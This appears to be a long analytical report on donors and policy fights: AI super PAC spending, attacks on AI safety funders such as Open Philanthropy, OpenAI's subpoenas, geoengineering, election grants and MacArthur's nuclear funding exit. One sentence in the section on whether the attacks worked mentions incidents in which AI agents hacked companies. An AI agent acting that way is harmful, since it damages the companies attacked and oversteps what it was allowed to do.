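Leading the Future supported 26 candidates in primaries completed by July, and 25 of them won, according to CNBC. Super PACs like to publicise such records because a politician who believes them will want the group's support and fear its opposition. But AI groups mostly backed incumbents, who nearly always win.

Suppose a super PAC supports 80 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 20 who each have a 50% chance. If its money has no effect, it can still expect

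$$80 \times 0.98 + 20 \times 0.5 = 88.4$$

wins out of 100. If its money raises each close candidate's chance from 50% to 60%, which would be an impressive effect, it can expect 90.4. The overall win rate is almost the same whether the money works very well or does nothing.

Fairshake had a similar record in 2026. Its spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If those 18 had been coin tosses, it would have won nine on average, and chance would often have moved the number up or down by two, so ten wins are what one would expect from a super PAC that had no influence on the results.

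Counting dollars instead of races can also mislead. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to losing campaigns, including most of the $64 million that the crypto industry spent trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. But a donor who spends only on close races will lose many of them even if every advertisement works, and will lose more in a bad year for the party he supports. It would be fairer to compare funded candidates with similar candidates in the same year who received nothing.

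Donors can benefit from spending even on safe seats. Crypto super PACs spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats. They would have spent far less evenly if they were trying to win the closest races. White thinks such spending buys or rewards loyalty. If so, donors should judge it by how those members treat them in office, rather than by the election result.

### Whether the money drew attention to AI

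Anthropic said that its gifts were partly meant to make people think more about AI policy. A donor could achieve that aim even if all its preferred candidates lost. Bores told *The Intercept* that the spending on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

The advertisements themselves probably did little of this. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI, much as Steyer's had often avoided climate change. Other groups campaigned openly on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, ran advertisements in four states about candidates' positions on AI.

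Voters became more concerned anyway, but they had plenty of other reasons to. AI was affecting their jobs, and companies wanted to build data centres near their homes. Local voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI had risen in importance to voters more than any other issue, but ranked only 29th of 39.

Piper argued before the New York primary that this growing interest was why Leading the Future could not copy Fairshake. Few voters think about cryptocurrency, so the crypto industry can punish its critics without a backlash, but voters who already distrust AI may side with a candidate the AI industry attacks. This is probably part of the explanation, but Fairshake's most expensive campaign also failed in 2026, even though cryptocurrency had not become a major public concern. The swing to the Democrats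 and the choice of candidates must therefore also have mattered.

The super PACs probably had more influence on the attention of politicians, reporters and other donors, who follow campaign spending much more closely than voters do. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of the $80 million arrived in the last ten days of June, around the time of the New York primary. The group's organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favour regulation. If they were right, Leading the Future's $8 million campaign against Bores helped its opponents raise more than twice as much.

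## How an issue comes to be seen as a donor's personal cause

Public First's organisers said in 2026 that the AI industry's attacks on candidates had brought them new donors. Their opponents argue that fear of AI is the project of a few billionaires, and that officials can therefore ignore it.

*Personalisation* happens when people come to see an issue as the project of the donor who funds it. A legislator who might have accepted the evidence about a risk then also has to defend being on the donor's side. Four conditions probably make this more likely:

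- People can trace the money to one person.
- An opponent gains something by naming that person.
- The person is partisan, disgraced or financially interested in the outcome.
- The issue has few other visible supporters.

Testing these conditions requires distinguishing attacks on a donor from the effects of those attacks. Opponents may attack a donor by name without persuading anyone, and a proposal may fail for reasons unrelated to its donor even if opponents mentioned the donor constantly.

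### How criticism of Open Philanthropy became partisan

Bordelon's Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), covered the Horizon fellowship as well as tens of millions of dollars in Open Philanthropy grants to researchers at think tanks that advise Washington on AI and biosecurity. RAND alone had received more than $15 million that spring.

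The AI researchers Bordelon quoted as critics of the network wanted Congress to do more about existing AI systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might give AI serious attention only once, so the choice of topic mattered a great deal.

Other outlets soon retold the story with a different emphasis. Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although Open Philanthropy's website said that its fellows would help draft legislation. But Horizon had encouraged suspicion by not answering when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. A few days later, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in the capital, most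 of them linked to effective altruism.

Conservative outlets also presented the donors as partisan. The Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy "left-wing billionaire-backed" and pointed out that Moskovitz and Tuna had given overwhelmingly to Democrats. Its article also named two Republican senators who had Horizon fellows, which weakens the suggestion of a left-wing effort. The New American accused Open Philanthropy of using fear to justify government control, which it called a tactic from the "authoritarian playbook". It also misreported a $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, as $5.2 billion.

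Neither article added much to Politico's reporting. The original critics had feared that the donors would protect AI companies from regulation, while the conservative outlets presented the same grants as leading to too much regulation.

### Did the donors have something to gain?

The critics had a serious case. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, had married Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been roommates with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the following year.

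RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend Open Philanthropy's grants at his own discretion. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, circulated a plan to require licences for advanced AI. He said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the document was unfinished. That September, Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. RAND said it had reviewed his role for conflicts of interest and that funders could not influence its findings.

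Critics thought licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and leave smaller ones alone. Both could be right, because licensing could protect the leading companies from start-ups that try to match their models while sparing those that build smaller ones. Suppose a licence costs $20 million and only the most powerful models need one. That is 0.4% of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion a year, but a fifth of the budget of a start-up with $100 million that wants to compete at the frontier. A start-up that builds smaller models pays nothing.

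Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the charge. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that Open Philanthropy also funded people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy, and later moved the shares to his charity.

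That transfer dealt with his personal gain, but a charity that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away if Anthropic prospers. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next large increase in this kind of funding depends on two stock-market listings. Coefficient supports Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's systems and runs on a $36 million grant. Such a group may be independent, but the growth of its field's budget depends partly on the success of the companies it examines.

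These conflicts are a good reason for full disclosure, which David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, demanded in 2023. They also affect how much weight officials should give to agreement among experts. Agreement among ten think tanks with one funder is weaker evidence than agreement among ten with separate funders. But the conflicts are not evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous, which depends on how the systems behave.

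### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI began sending subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give testimony, to charities that opposed its conversion from a non-profit structure. It wanted to know who funded the charities, because it suspected that Elon Musk or another competitor was behind them. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival, had sued to stop the conversion.

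*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits. Many of the subpoenas asked for every funder a group had ever had and for its documents about OpenAI's restructuring. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had one employee, was told to list its donors with dates and amounts. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, cited its income of less than $75,000 the previous year as a sign that Musk was not funding it.

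Some requests had little to do with Musk. OpenAI asked Encode, a three-person group that had worked on California's AI safety law SB 53, for all its documents and communications about that law. It reportedly asked another group about SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed.

OpenAI had reasons to ask some questions. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing OpenAI's restructuring, and in 2015 Musk had given $10 million to another group the company questioned, the Future of Life Institute. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to find conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary complained that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". Encode's Nathan Calvin replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that people would do this work because they cared about it.

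OpenAI could have served its stated purpose by asking only about Musk's money, but it requested information about every donor. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it hard to see how the requests were relevant to the lawsuit. In August, after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain, the court said it was reconsidering an earlier decision to allow some of the inquiry. A magistrate judge then blocked further discovery about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

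OpenAI's subpoenas harmed the groups regardless of what the answers were. Johnston did not have to produce everything OpenAI wanted, but every insurer he approached refused to cover his organisation, at least one because of the dispute. Encode avoided large legal bills only because its lawyers worked for free. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that several groups called the subpoenas intimidation. The San Francisco Foundation, which had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk, complained that people were now discussing the subpoenas instead of the restructuring.

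### From David Sacks to the White House memo

In the week that Kwon defended the subpoenas, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of setting itself up as an enemy of the administration (*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). In November 2025 he also attacked donors, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He named Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried was by then in prison for fraud, and his charitable fund had closed three years earlier.

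Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and estimated that a few donors had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. That total is plausible, since AI safety funders spent over half that amount in 2025 alone. But much of the money paid for technical research, and the size of the total does not show that the spending changed public opinion.

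As evidence of its effect, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index*, which reports the same figures, gives 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. American grants to Washington think tanks are unlikely to explain Dutch opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the risks that these donors emphasise.

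#### The September 2026 campaign

The argument became much more prominent on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned with a public warning that drew more than 170 million views. Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei then called for ways to slow the development of the most powerful systems. Trump answered that fears of AI taking over were a hoax. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Sacks, by then no longer AI czar, repeated his claim about the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

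For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo by a Trump political adviser that was circulating in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. The adviser mentioned Bankman-Fried without connecting him to the policies under attack, and counted Amodei among the people who built the movement, though Amodei denies belonging to it. The main target had therefore changed from Moskovitz, the largest donor, to the head of a company. Amodei was a more useful target because he was more famous than Moskovitz and was about to take Anthropic public.

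Other publications linked the money to more recipients. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) questioned whether organisations that warn about AI are independent. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* traced fellowships for AI journalists to Moskovitz through Tarbell, a non-profit that has placed reporters at NBC News, Bloomberg and *The Guardian*. In October, Wang (2026) alleged a premeditated effort across political committees, charities and research groups in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*.

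Johnston directed the same accusation at the critics in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He collected over 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, all of which became much more common after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, including Leading the Future and Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. He conceded that AI safety groups are also well funded and that some of the critics had no known industry links. Johnston is an interested party, since OpenAI had subpoenaed his organisation. He also chose accounts because they promoted the attack, so his data show that industry figures took part, but not what share of the criticism came from them or whether they coordinated it.

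Progressives attacked the donors as oligarchs. According to the subtitle of Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026), Silicon Valley's elite adopted the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) argued in November that people who truly feared catastrophe would give up some of their other political preferences to prevent it. Conservatives attacked the donors as progressives, so a donor who is rich, gives to Democrats and owns shares in AI companies can offend both sides.

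#### Whether the attacks worked

The campaign doesn't seem to have persuaded the public. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Nolan and Forlini thought hostility to AI had grown since the campaign began. But Coxon's resignation and a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked companies happened at about the same time, so concern might have risen even faster without the campaign.

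By then AI safety also had many other visible supporters. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was calling colleagues to a briefing on AI's dangers, and that Ted Cruz, who usually stresses competition with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Some conservatives had broken with the industry a year earlier. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and the Texas state senator Angela Paxton opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate dropped the plan by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. McQue's public radio guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), describes a range of competing camps, though others saw two sides.

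An issue can still be seen as a donor's personal cause after it gains new supporters, because opponents can say that the donor bought them too. *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* quotes the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, who said that effective altruism's "donor class is all Bay Area progressives". He alleged that people from the Center for AI Safety had created Humans First, a group aimed at conservatives, as a Trojan horse. A politician with her own voters, such as Greene, is much harder to dismiss this way than a new organisation.

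The campaign may have mattered more inside the White House. The memo's author wrote it with Trump in mind, and a senior official told Curi and Caputo that colleagues had advised against a meeting with Amodei months before because he was "a little too weird" for the president. An attack on a donor or an ally can work without persuading most voters if it persuades one powerful reader. Trump had other reasons to resist regulation, including China and the stock market, so it is hard to say how much the attack influenced him.

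### Bill Gates and solar geoengineering

*Solar geoengineering* means deliberately reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. The best-known proposal is to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Bill Gates began paying for research into it in 2007 and later gave to Harvard's Solar Geoengineering Research Program. The Hewlett and Sloan foundations and Open Philanthropy also supported the programme.

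Harvard scientists planned a small outdoor test called the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. A balloon would rise to about 20 kilometres, release up to two kilograms of a substance such as powdered chalk, and fly back through the plume to measure how the particles behaved. Before that, the team wanted to fly the balloon from northern Sweden in June 2021 to test its equipment, without releasing anything.

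News reports and social media posts in early 2021 presented Harvard's planned solar geoengineering experiment as Bill Gates's plan to dim the sun. Gates was only one of several funders, but few readers had heard of the Hewlett Foundation, another funder, while many already knew conspiracy theories about Gates and vaccines. People can therefore associate a project with the donor they recognise, however much of the money he gave.

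#### Objections that had nothing to do with Gates

The Saami Council represents organisations of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and Russia. In February 2021, the council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to SCoPEx's advisory committee and asked for the flight to be cancelled. The groups complained that the researchers had arranged the flight without consulting the Saami, the Swedish government or Swedish researchers. They also argued that the technology could have catastrophic consequences. If a government used it for decades and then suddenly stopped, the suppressed warming would return within years. The prospect of a cheap way to cool the planet could also weaken efforts to cut emissions.

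If a public science agency had paid for SCoPEx, only the claims about Gates's character and motives would have disappeared. The warnings about sudden warming and weaker emissions cuts would have been just as strong, and the complaint about consultation would have remained unless the agency had asked the Saami first. The groups' objection that Harvard had appointed the advisory committee itself would have been somewhat weaker, because a public agency would have brought more outside oversight.

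In March 2021 the advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden. Harvard ended the project three years later without releasing any particles. This timing suggests that consent and the technology mattered more to the outcome than Gates did. An earlier British project supports that view. Public research councils, rather than a billionaire donor, paid for SPICE, which planned to spray water from a balloon about a kilometre up. Its leaders cancelled the test in 2012, after campaigners opposed it and people raised concerns about rules and a patent application.

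#### The state bans

In 2024, Tennessee banned the release of substances intended to affect temperature, weather or sunlight. Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025, and Florida's law allows fines of up to $100,000. Opponents of geoengineering often mention Bill Gates, but these laws apply to anyone. A particular concern in Tennessee's bill was experiments by the federal government.

Many supporters of the bans also believed the *chemtrails* theory, which holds that aircraft secretly spray chemicals on the public. Tingley and Wagner surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2016 for *Solar geoengineering and the chemtrails conspiracy on social media* (2017). About 10% thought it was completely true that the government had a secret programme of this kind, and another 20% to 30% thought it was somewhat true. These beliefs were common years before the Swedish flight made Gates's support famous.

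Debnath and colleagues (2023), in *Conspiracy spillovers and geoengineering*, analysed about 815,000 English-language tweets with a geoengineering hashtag from 2009 to 2021. Negative emotion increased after announcements of projects and experiments, and positive emotion increased after events about governing the technology. People who use such a hashtag are far from typical citizens, but the pattern still gives researchers a reason to decide how an experiment will be overseen before they announce it, whoever funds it.

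The theory probably spread more easily because it had a familiar villain in Gates. Little suggests that legislators would have left geoengineering alone without him. Opponents were very successful at making the issue about him, but that was probably not why the research stopped.

### Mark Zuckerberg's grants to election offices

Election administration is a useful comparison because researchers have measured the effects of the donor's money. In 2020 local officials had to run a presidential election during a pandemic, with more postal votes and fewer willing poll workers. Congress provided $400 million, far less than many experts thought necessary. Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, then gave about $350 million to the Center for Tech and Civic Life, a non-profit that made grants to nearly 2,500 election offices. They gave roughly $70 million more through another group.

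Republicans called the money "Zuckerbucks" and said it had helped Joe Biden by raising turnout in Democratic cities. Zuckerberg said he only wanted to help people vote. Most of the conditions for personalisation were present: almost all the money came from one couple, Republicans could use it to explain their defeat, and many of them already believed that Facebook favoured Democrats.

In *Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?*, Lal and Thompson (2024) tested the accusation that the grants helped Democrats. Democratic-leaning counties were more likely to apply for grants and receive them, so comparing all funded counties with all others would have been misleading. They instead compared the funded counties with unfunded ones, weighted so that the two groups' average turnout and presidential results before 2020 matched. If the grants had helped Biden, he should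 have done better in the funded counties than in the weighted comparison group.

| Outcome | Estimated average effect of a grant | Largest effect the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share | 0.02 to 0.36 percentage points | 0.58 percentage points |
| Turnout | −0.03 to 0.13 percentage points | 0.40 percentage points |

The last column gives the highest upper limit of the study's 95% confidence intervals. Lal and Thompson concluded that the grants' effect was probably too small to have changed who won the presidency. The study provides stronger evidence against a large partisan effect than against a tiny one, and a tiny effect could matter in a state won by a fraction of a point.

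Legislatures began banning private election grants in 2021, before this evidence was available, and Lal and Thompson counted 24 states that had restricted them. A voter could reasonably support a ban even if the grants gave nobody an advantage, on the principle that one billionaire should not pay for elections. But a ban does not replace the money. When Pennsylvania banned private grants in 2022, it also created a $45 million state fund for county election offices. Where a legislature passes only the ban, the view that the grants are one donor's personal cause can leave officials with neither private nor public support.

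### Experiments on naming donors

The election grants show how politicians reacted to a donor, and two experiments show how ordinary people react when they learn who paid for a campaign advertisement.

In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky showed participants an attack advertisement from an outside group and gave a randomly chosen subset information about the group's donors. These participants supported the attacked candidate more than the others did, which suggests that they discounted the advertisement. The effect depended on how the researchers presented the information, so a donor's name in a long list may have much less effect than a clear summary.

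In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Ridout, Franz and Fowler used an online survey experiment to vary an advertisement's sponsor and what participants learned about its funding. When participants knew nothing about the donors, an unknown group's advertisement was more persuasive than a candidate's. Disclosing the donors removed this advantage, leaving the two advertisements about equally persuasive.

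These results apply only loosely to research and advice on technology risks. In both experiments, people judged an unfamiliar group after one message and one disclosure. A congressional aide who has worked with a think tank for five years knows its record and probably its funders. She can also check the evidence in a report, which a viewer cannot do with a 30-second attack ad. But neither experiment included an opponent who repeated the donor's name every week, as Sacks and his allies did.

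The findings apply best to new organisations with uninformative names. If such a group's influence depends partly on people not knowing who funds it, it could lose some of that influence when a reporter finds out. It would do better to publish its funders from the start. Disclosure will not satisfy a determined opponent, but the group becomes much harder to accuse of acting covertly. No experiment has yet tested how legislators or their staff react when they learn who funded a report on AI or biosecurity.

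### When a donor's name becomes a party signal

Voters who know little about an issue often judge it by who supports it. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, found that US news coverage of climate change contained far more messages from Democratic politicians than from organised sceptics, and that Republicans' scepticism followed the Democratic messages. Republicans seem to have moved away from a position partly because they learned that Democrats held it. Other researchers had blamed their scepticism mainly on campaigns by industry and conservative think tanks.

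Timing alone cannot establish the cause, and the sceptics' campaigns could have influenced Republican politicians without appearing in the news. If the finding is right, however, an accurate message can lose support because of who delivers it. Moskovitz is a donor rather than a party leader, and most voters could not name him, but an opponent who calls him a left-wing billionaire gives them a party cue. The memo about effective altruism used abortion and veganism in the same way.

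Such a cue can defeat a bill without changing average support very much. Suppose a bill in the Senate has the support of 35 of 50 Democrats and 30 of 50 Republicans, a total of 65. Opponents then link it to a Democratic donor. Three more Democrats decide to support it, and 12 Republicans drop out. The new total is

$$38 + 18 = 56,$$

which is a majority but four votes short of the 60 that most bills need. A proposal on a niche technology risk is especially vulnerable, because few senators have a strong reason of their own to stay.

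A donor who doesn't want an issue to be seen as a personal cause has to make sure that supporters from both parties are visible early. In 1991, Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, provided that visible support by backing an amendment from Sam Nunn, a Democrat. This is harder after an opponent has linked the issue to one party.

### Why opponents left Buffett alone

The nuclear fuel bank's private money also came from a famous donor, Warren Buffett, and his role was public knowledge. He had openly supported Democratic candidates, yet the developing countries that resisted the bank did not campaign against him.

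| Case | One traceable donor | Opponents gain by naming the donor | Partisan, disgraced or interested donor | Few other visible supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 2023 | Largely | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| AI safety, late 2026 | Largely | Yes | Yes | No |
| SCoPEx | No, but one famous donor | Yes | In opponents' view | Yes |
| 2020 election grants | Yes | Yes | In opponents' view | Partly |
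| Fuel bank | Yes | Hardly | Not to the IAEA's members | No |

Argentina and Egypt were in dispute with powerful supplier states, so blaming an American investor would have weakened their argument. Buffett's politics did not matter to them. Governments also provided most of the money, and the IAEA would own the fuel bank, so Buffett had little to control.

NTI helped keep the issue from being seen as a donor's personal cause by staying in the background while the IAEA decided. Horizon's fellows also worked under public officials, but no comparable group of governments contributed money alongside Open Philanthropy.

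The fuel bank fits the four conditions, but one case isn't enough to tell which of them protected it. It also never had to win over American voters or survive a US election. A fairer test would take a large sample of donor-funded proposals, score each on the four conditions before checking whether it succeeded, and compare proposals that needed the same kind of approval. The results would still need careful interpretation. SCoPEx, for example, scores high on most of the conditions but probably failed for other reasons.

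## What happens when the main funder leaves

Warren Buffett extended his deadline for the nuclear fuel bank three times rather than withdraw his money. Other donors have left before the work they paid for was finished. When a departing donor supplied a third of a field's money, researchers and advocates can lose their jobs even if their work was good.

### Why donors leave

Some donors plan from the start to leave. The Hewlett Foundation ran a nuclear programme for seven years and made 128 grants worth $24.7 million, according to *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative*. As the programme wound down in 2014, it gave more money for strengthening grantees' organisations. A fixed term lets grantees plan, but it doesn't guarantee that another funder will replace the first. Good staff may also leave a year before the money runs out because they know the end date.

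A donor who leaves after a disappointing evaluation can do wider damage, since other donors may take the evaluation as a judgement on the whole field. Grantees can do even less about a change of leadership at a foundation. A new president usually has new priorities, and the programme officer who understood the old ones may move on, so a grantee may lose its grant even if its work is excellent. Families also change their plans. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, which had helped pay for the Washington dinners before Nunn-Lugar, broke up in 2001, and the family divided its money among new foundations.

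The most abrupt departures happen when a donor loses a fortune. Grantees get no warning, promised grants don't arrive, and creditors may demand the return of money that grantees have already spent. NTI nearly had to close when Ted Turner's AOL stock collapsed.

Foundations were leaving the nuclear field long before MacArthur did. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of foundations making grants in international security, which fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. MacArthur stayed and later increased its giving, so the field had more to lose when MacArthur left.

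### MacArthur's bet on bomb material

Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* describes how MacArthur's president, Julia Stasch, began in 2014 to close many of the foundation's programmes and concentrate on a few large, time-limited "Big Bets". In its nuclear Big Bet, MacArthur wanted all countries to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate their stocks. It hoped for a stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030.

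Between October 2014 and June 2020, MacArthur made 228 grants totalling $100.8 million to 88 organisations. That is about $17.5 million a year, or $14.4 million a year if spread over the seven calendar years covered by Toma's average of $15 million.

MacArthur hired the consultancy ORS Impact to judge whether the plan was working. *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), the firm's report, draws on interviews, surveys and an analysis of what members of Congress had said and done about nuclear weapons. The consultants found that grantees had produced plenty of credible proposals and that officials valued their advice.

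One of the clearest examples was a South Carolina plant meant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Grantees argued for years that the plant was risky and proposed other ways to dispose of the plutonium. Congress allowed the energy secretary to stop construction in 2017, and the project ended the next year. Officials confirmed that outside experts had helped turn opinion against it. But the estimated cost had also risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, which would have created opposition to any project.

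Grantees also persuaded members of Congress to fund research on submarine fuel that would be much harder to use in a bomb, at $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million from 2019. MacArthur paid for 18 congressional fellows, and senators who had hosted one introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills in the Congress elected in 2018. As with Horizon's fellows, this may be only because the fellows went to offices that already cared about the subject.

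The large changes MacArthur wanted did not happen. By 2020 the United States had abandoned the Iran nuclear deal and a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, and was leaving another that allowed observation flights. Grantees kept unofficial talks going with Russians, Iranians and North Koreans, but ORS Impact's consultants found little sign that these talks changed what governments did. Nuclear issues made up less than 1% of what members of Congress said in public between 2016 and 2019. The consultants saw no clear path to a stable treaty system by 2025 or to the global agreement that was supposed to follow it.

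MacArthur's board decided in late 2020 to end the programme, and grantees heard in February 2021. Valerie Chang, who led the nuclear team, gave the missing line of sight as the reason in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. John Palfrey had replaced Stasch as president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund. The board therefore considered a discouraging evaluation under a new president and without the person best placed to argue for continuing. Nothing MacArthur has published shows how much these changes affected the decision.

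### Whether the goal was a fair test

Few programmes could have passed MacArthur's test. The United States and Russia own about 90% of the world's nuclear weapons and the material for them, and no think tank would have persuaded them to give up all of it. ORS Impact acknowledged that outside groups can do little more than give advice and arrange talks, especially when there are few opportunities to change policy. It also listed some openings, such as Japan's stated commitment to reduce its plutonium, but these could lead only to much smaller gains.

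Five years is also a short trial for work that depends on a rare opportunity. Suppose there is a one in ten chance each year that a window opens for a major agreement. The chance that at least one opens within five years is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

A programme with perfectly prepared experts would have nothing large to show after five years about 59% of the time, although its chance of a large result within 20 years is 88%. Carnegie's nuclear programme was five years old in 1988, and an evaluator that year would have seen no sign of Nunn-Lugar.

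MacArthur's timing made the test harder. It had assumed that stabilising the treaties would take the full term of a sympathetic president elected in 2020, but it decided to leave at about the time Joe Biden won. In February 2021, the month grantees learned of the decision, the United States and Russia extended New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals. The consultants had thought the treaty's prospects were poor. The board's pessimism looks more justified over a longer period, because Russia invaded Ukraine a year later and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

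Missing the goal gave MacArthur's board a stronger reason to change the goal than to abandon the nuclear field. The foundation itself warned that the consultants had not assessed nuclear work in general, and called any wider use of their findings a misuse. In the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the head of that Washington group asked why the board hadn't moved its money to nuclear work with a better chance of success. The board does have a reasonable defence. Any programme can claim that its opportunity hasn't come yet, and MacArthur had said from the start that its Big Bets would end. Palfrey argued that a foundation that never closes programmes cannot change with the times.

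A fairer test would have been whether grantees were ready when a chance to change policy came, and whether officials used their work. By that test, the programme did fairly well on bomb material. It did less well in Congress, where some officials thought grantees misunderstood the legislative timetable.

### The last $30 million

MacArthur spent about $30 million on final grants. Ten organisations that it considered essential to the field, such as the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, shared $12.8 million that they could spend as they wished. Nearly half of the ten found some replacement money while the grants lasted, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). This result is modest because the evaluators counted any amount of new money, and most of the ten still worried about how they would keep going.

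Another $5.5 million was meant to bring new people and organisations into the field. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Since the funder was withdrawing a third of the field's money, recruiting people made little sense unless someone else had agreed to employ them.

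The programme ended earlier than MacArthur's staff had planned. The way it ended led them to think that a foundation should have a concrete plan for leaving from the start and communicate it clearly.

Grantees praised MacArthur for giving them nearly three years' notice. Their praise is probably sincere, but it is weak evidence that the exit went well, because some of them hoped for more money. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told Inside Philanthropy that his group was "keeping our channels open" in case the foundation reconsidered.

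### Toma's $5 million gap

In 2022 Toma expected Longview Philanthropy to replace $10 million of the $15 million a year that MacArthur had given, leaving the field $5 million, or 11%, short of its usual $47 million after 2023. She also predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Many experts could lose their jobs even if the field kept most of its money, because Longview would not necessarily support the people MacArthur had been paying.

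The fall was apparently much larger. In *Acknowledging Failure*, Cirincione cites the Peace and Security Funders Group for a total of only $23 million in 2023. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, quotes earlier totals from that group's database.

| Year | Reported private funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
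| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
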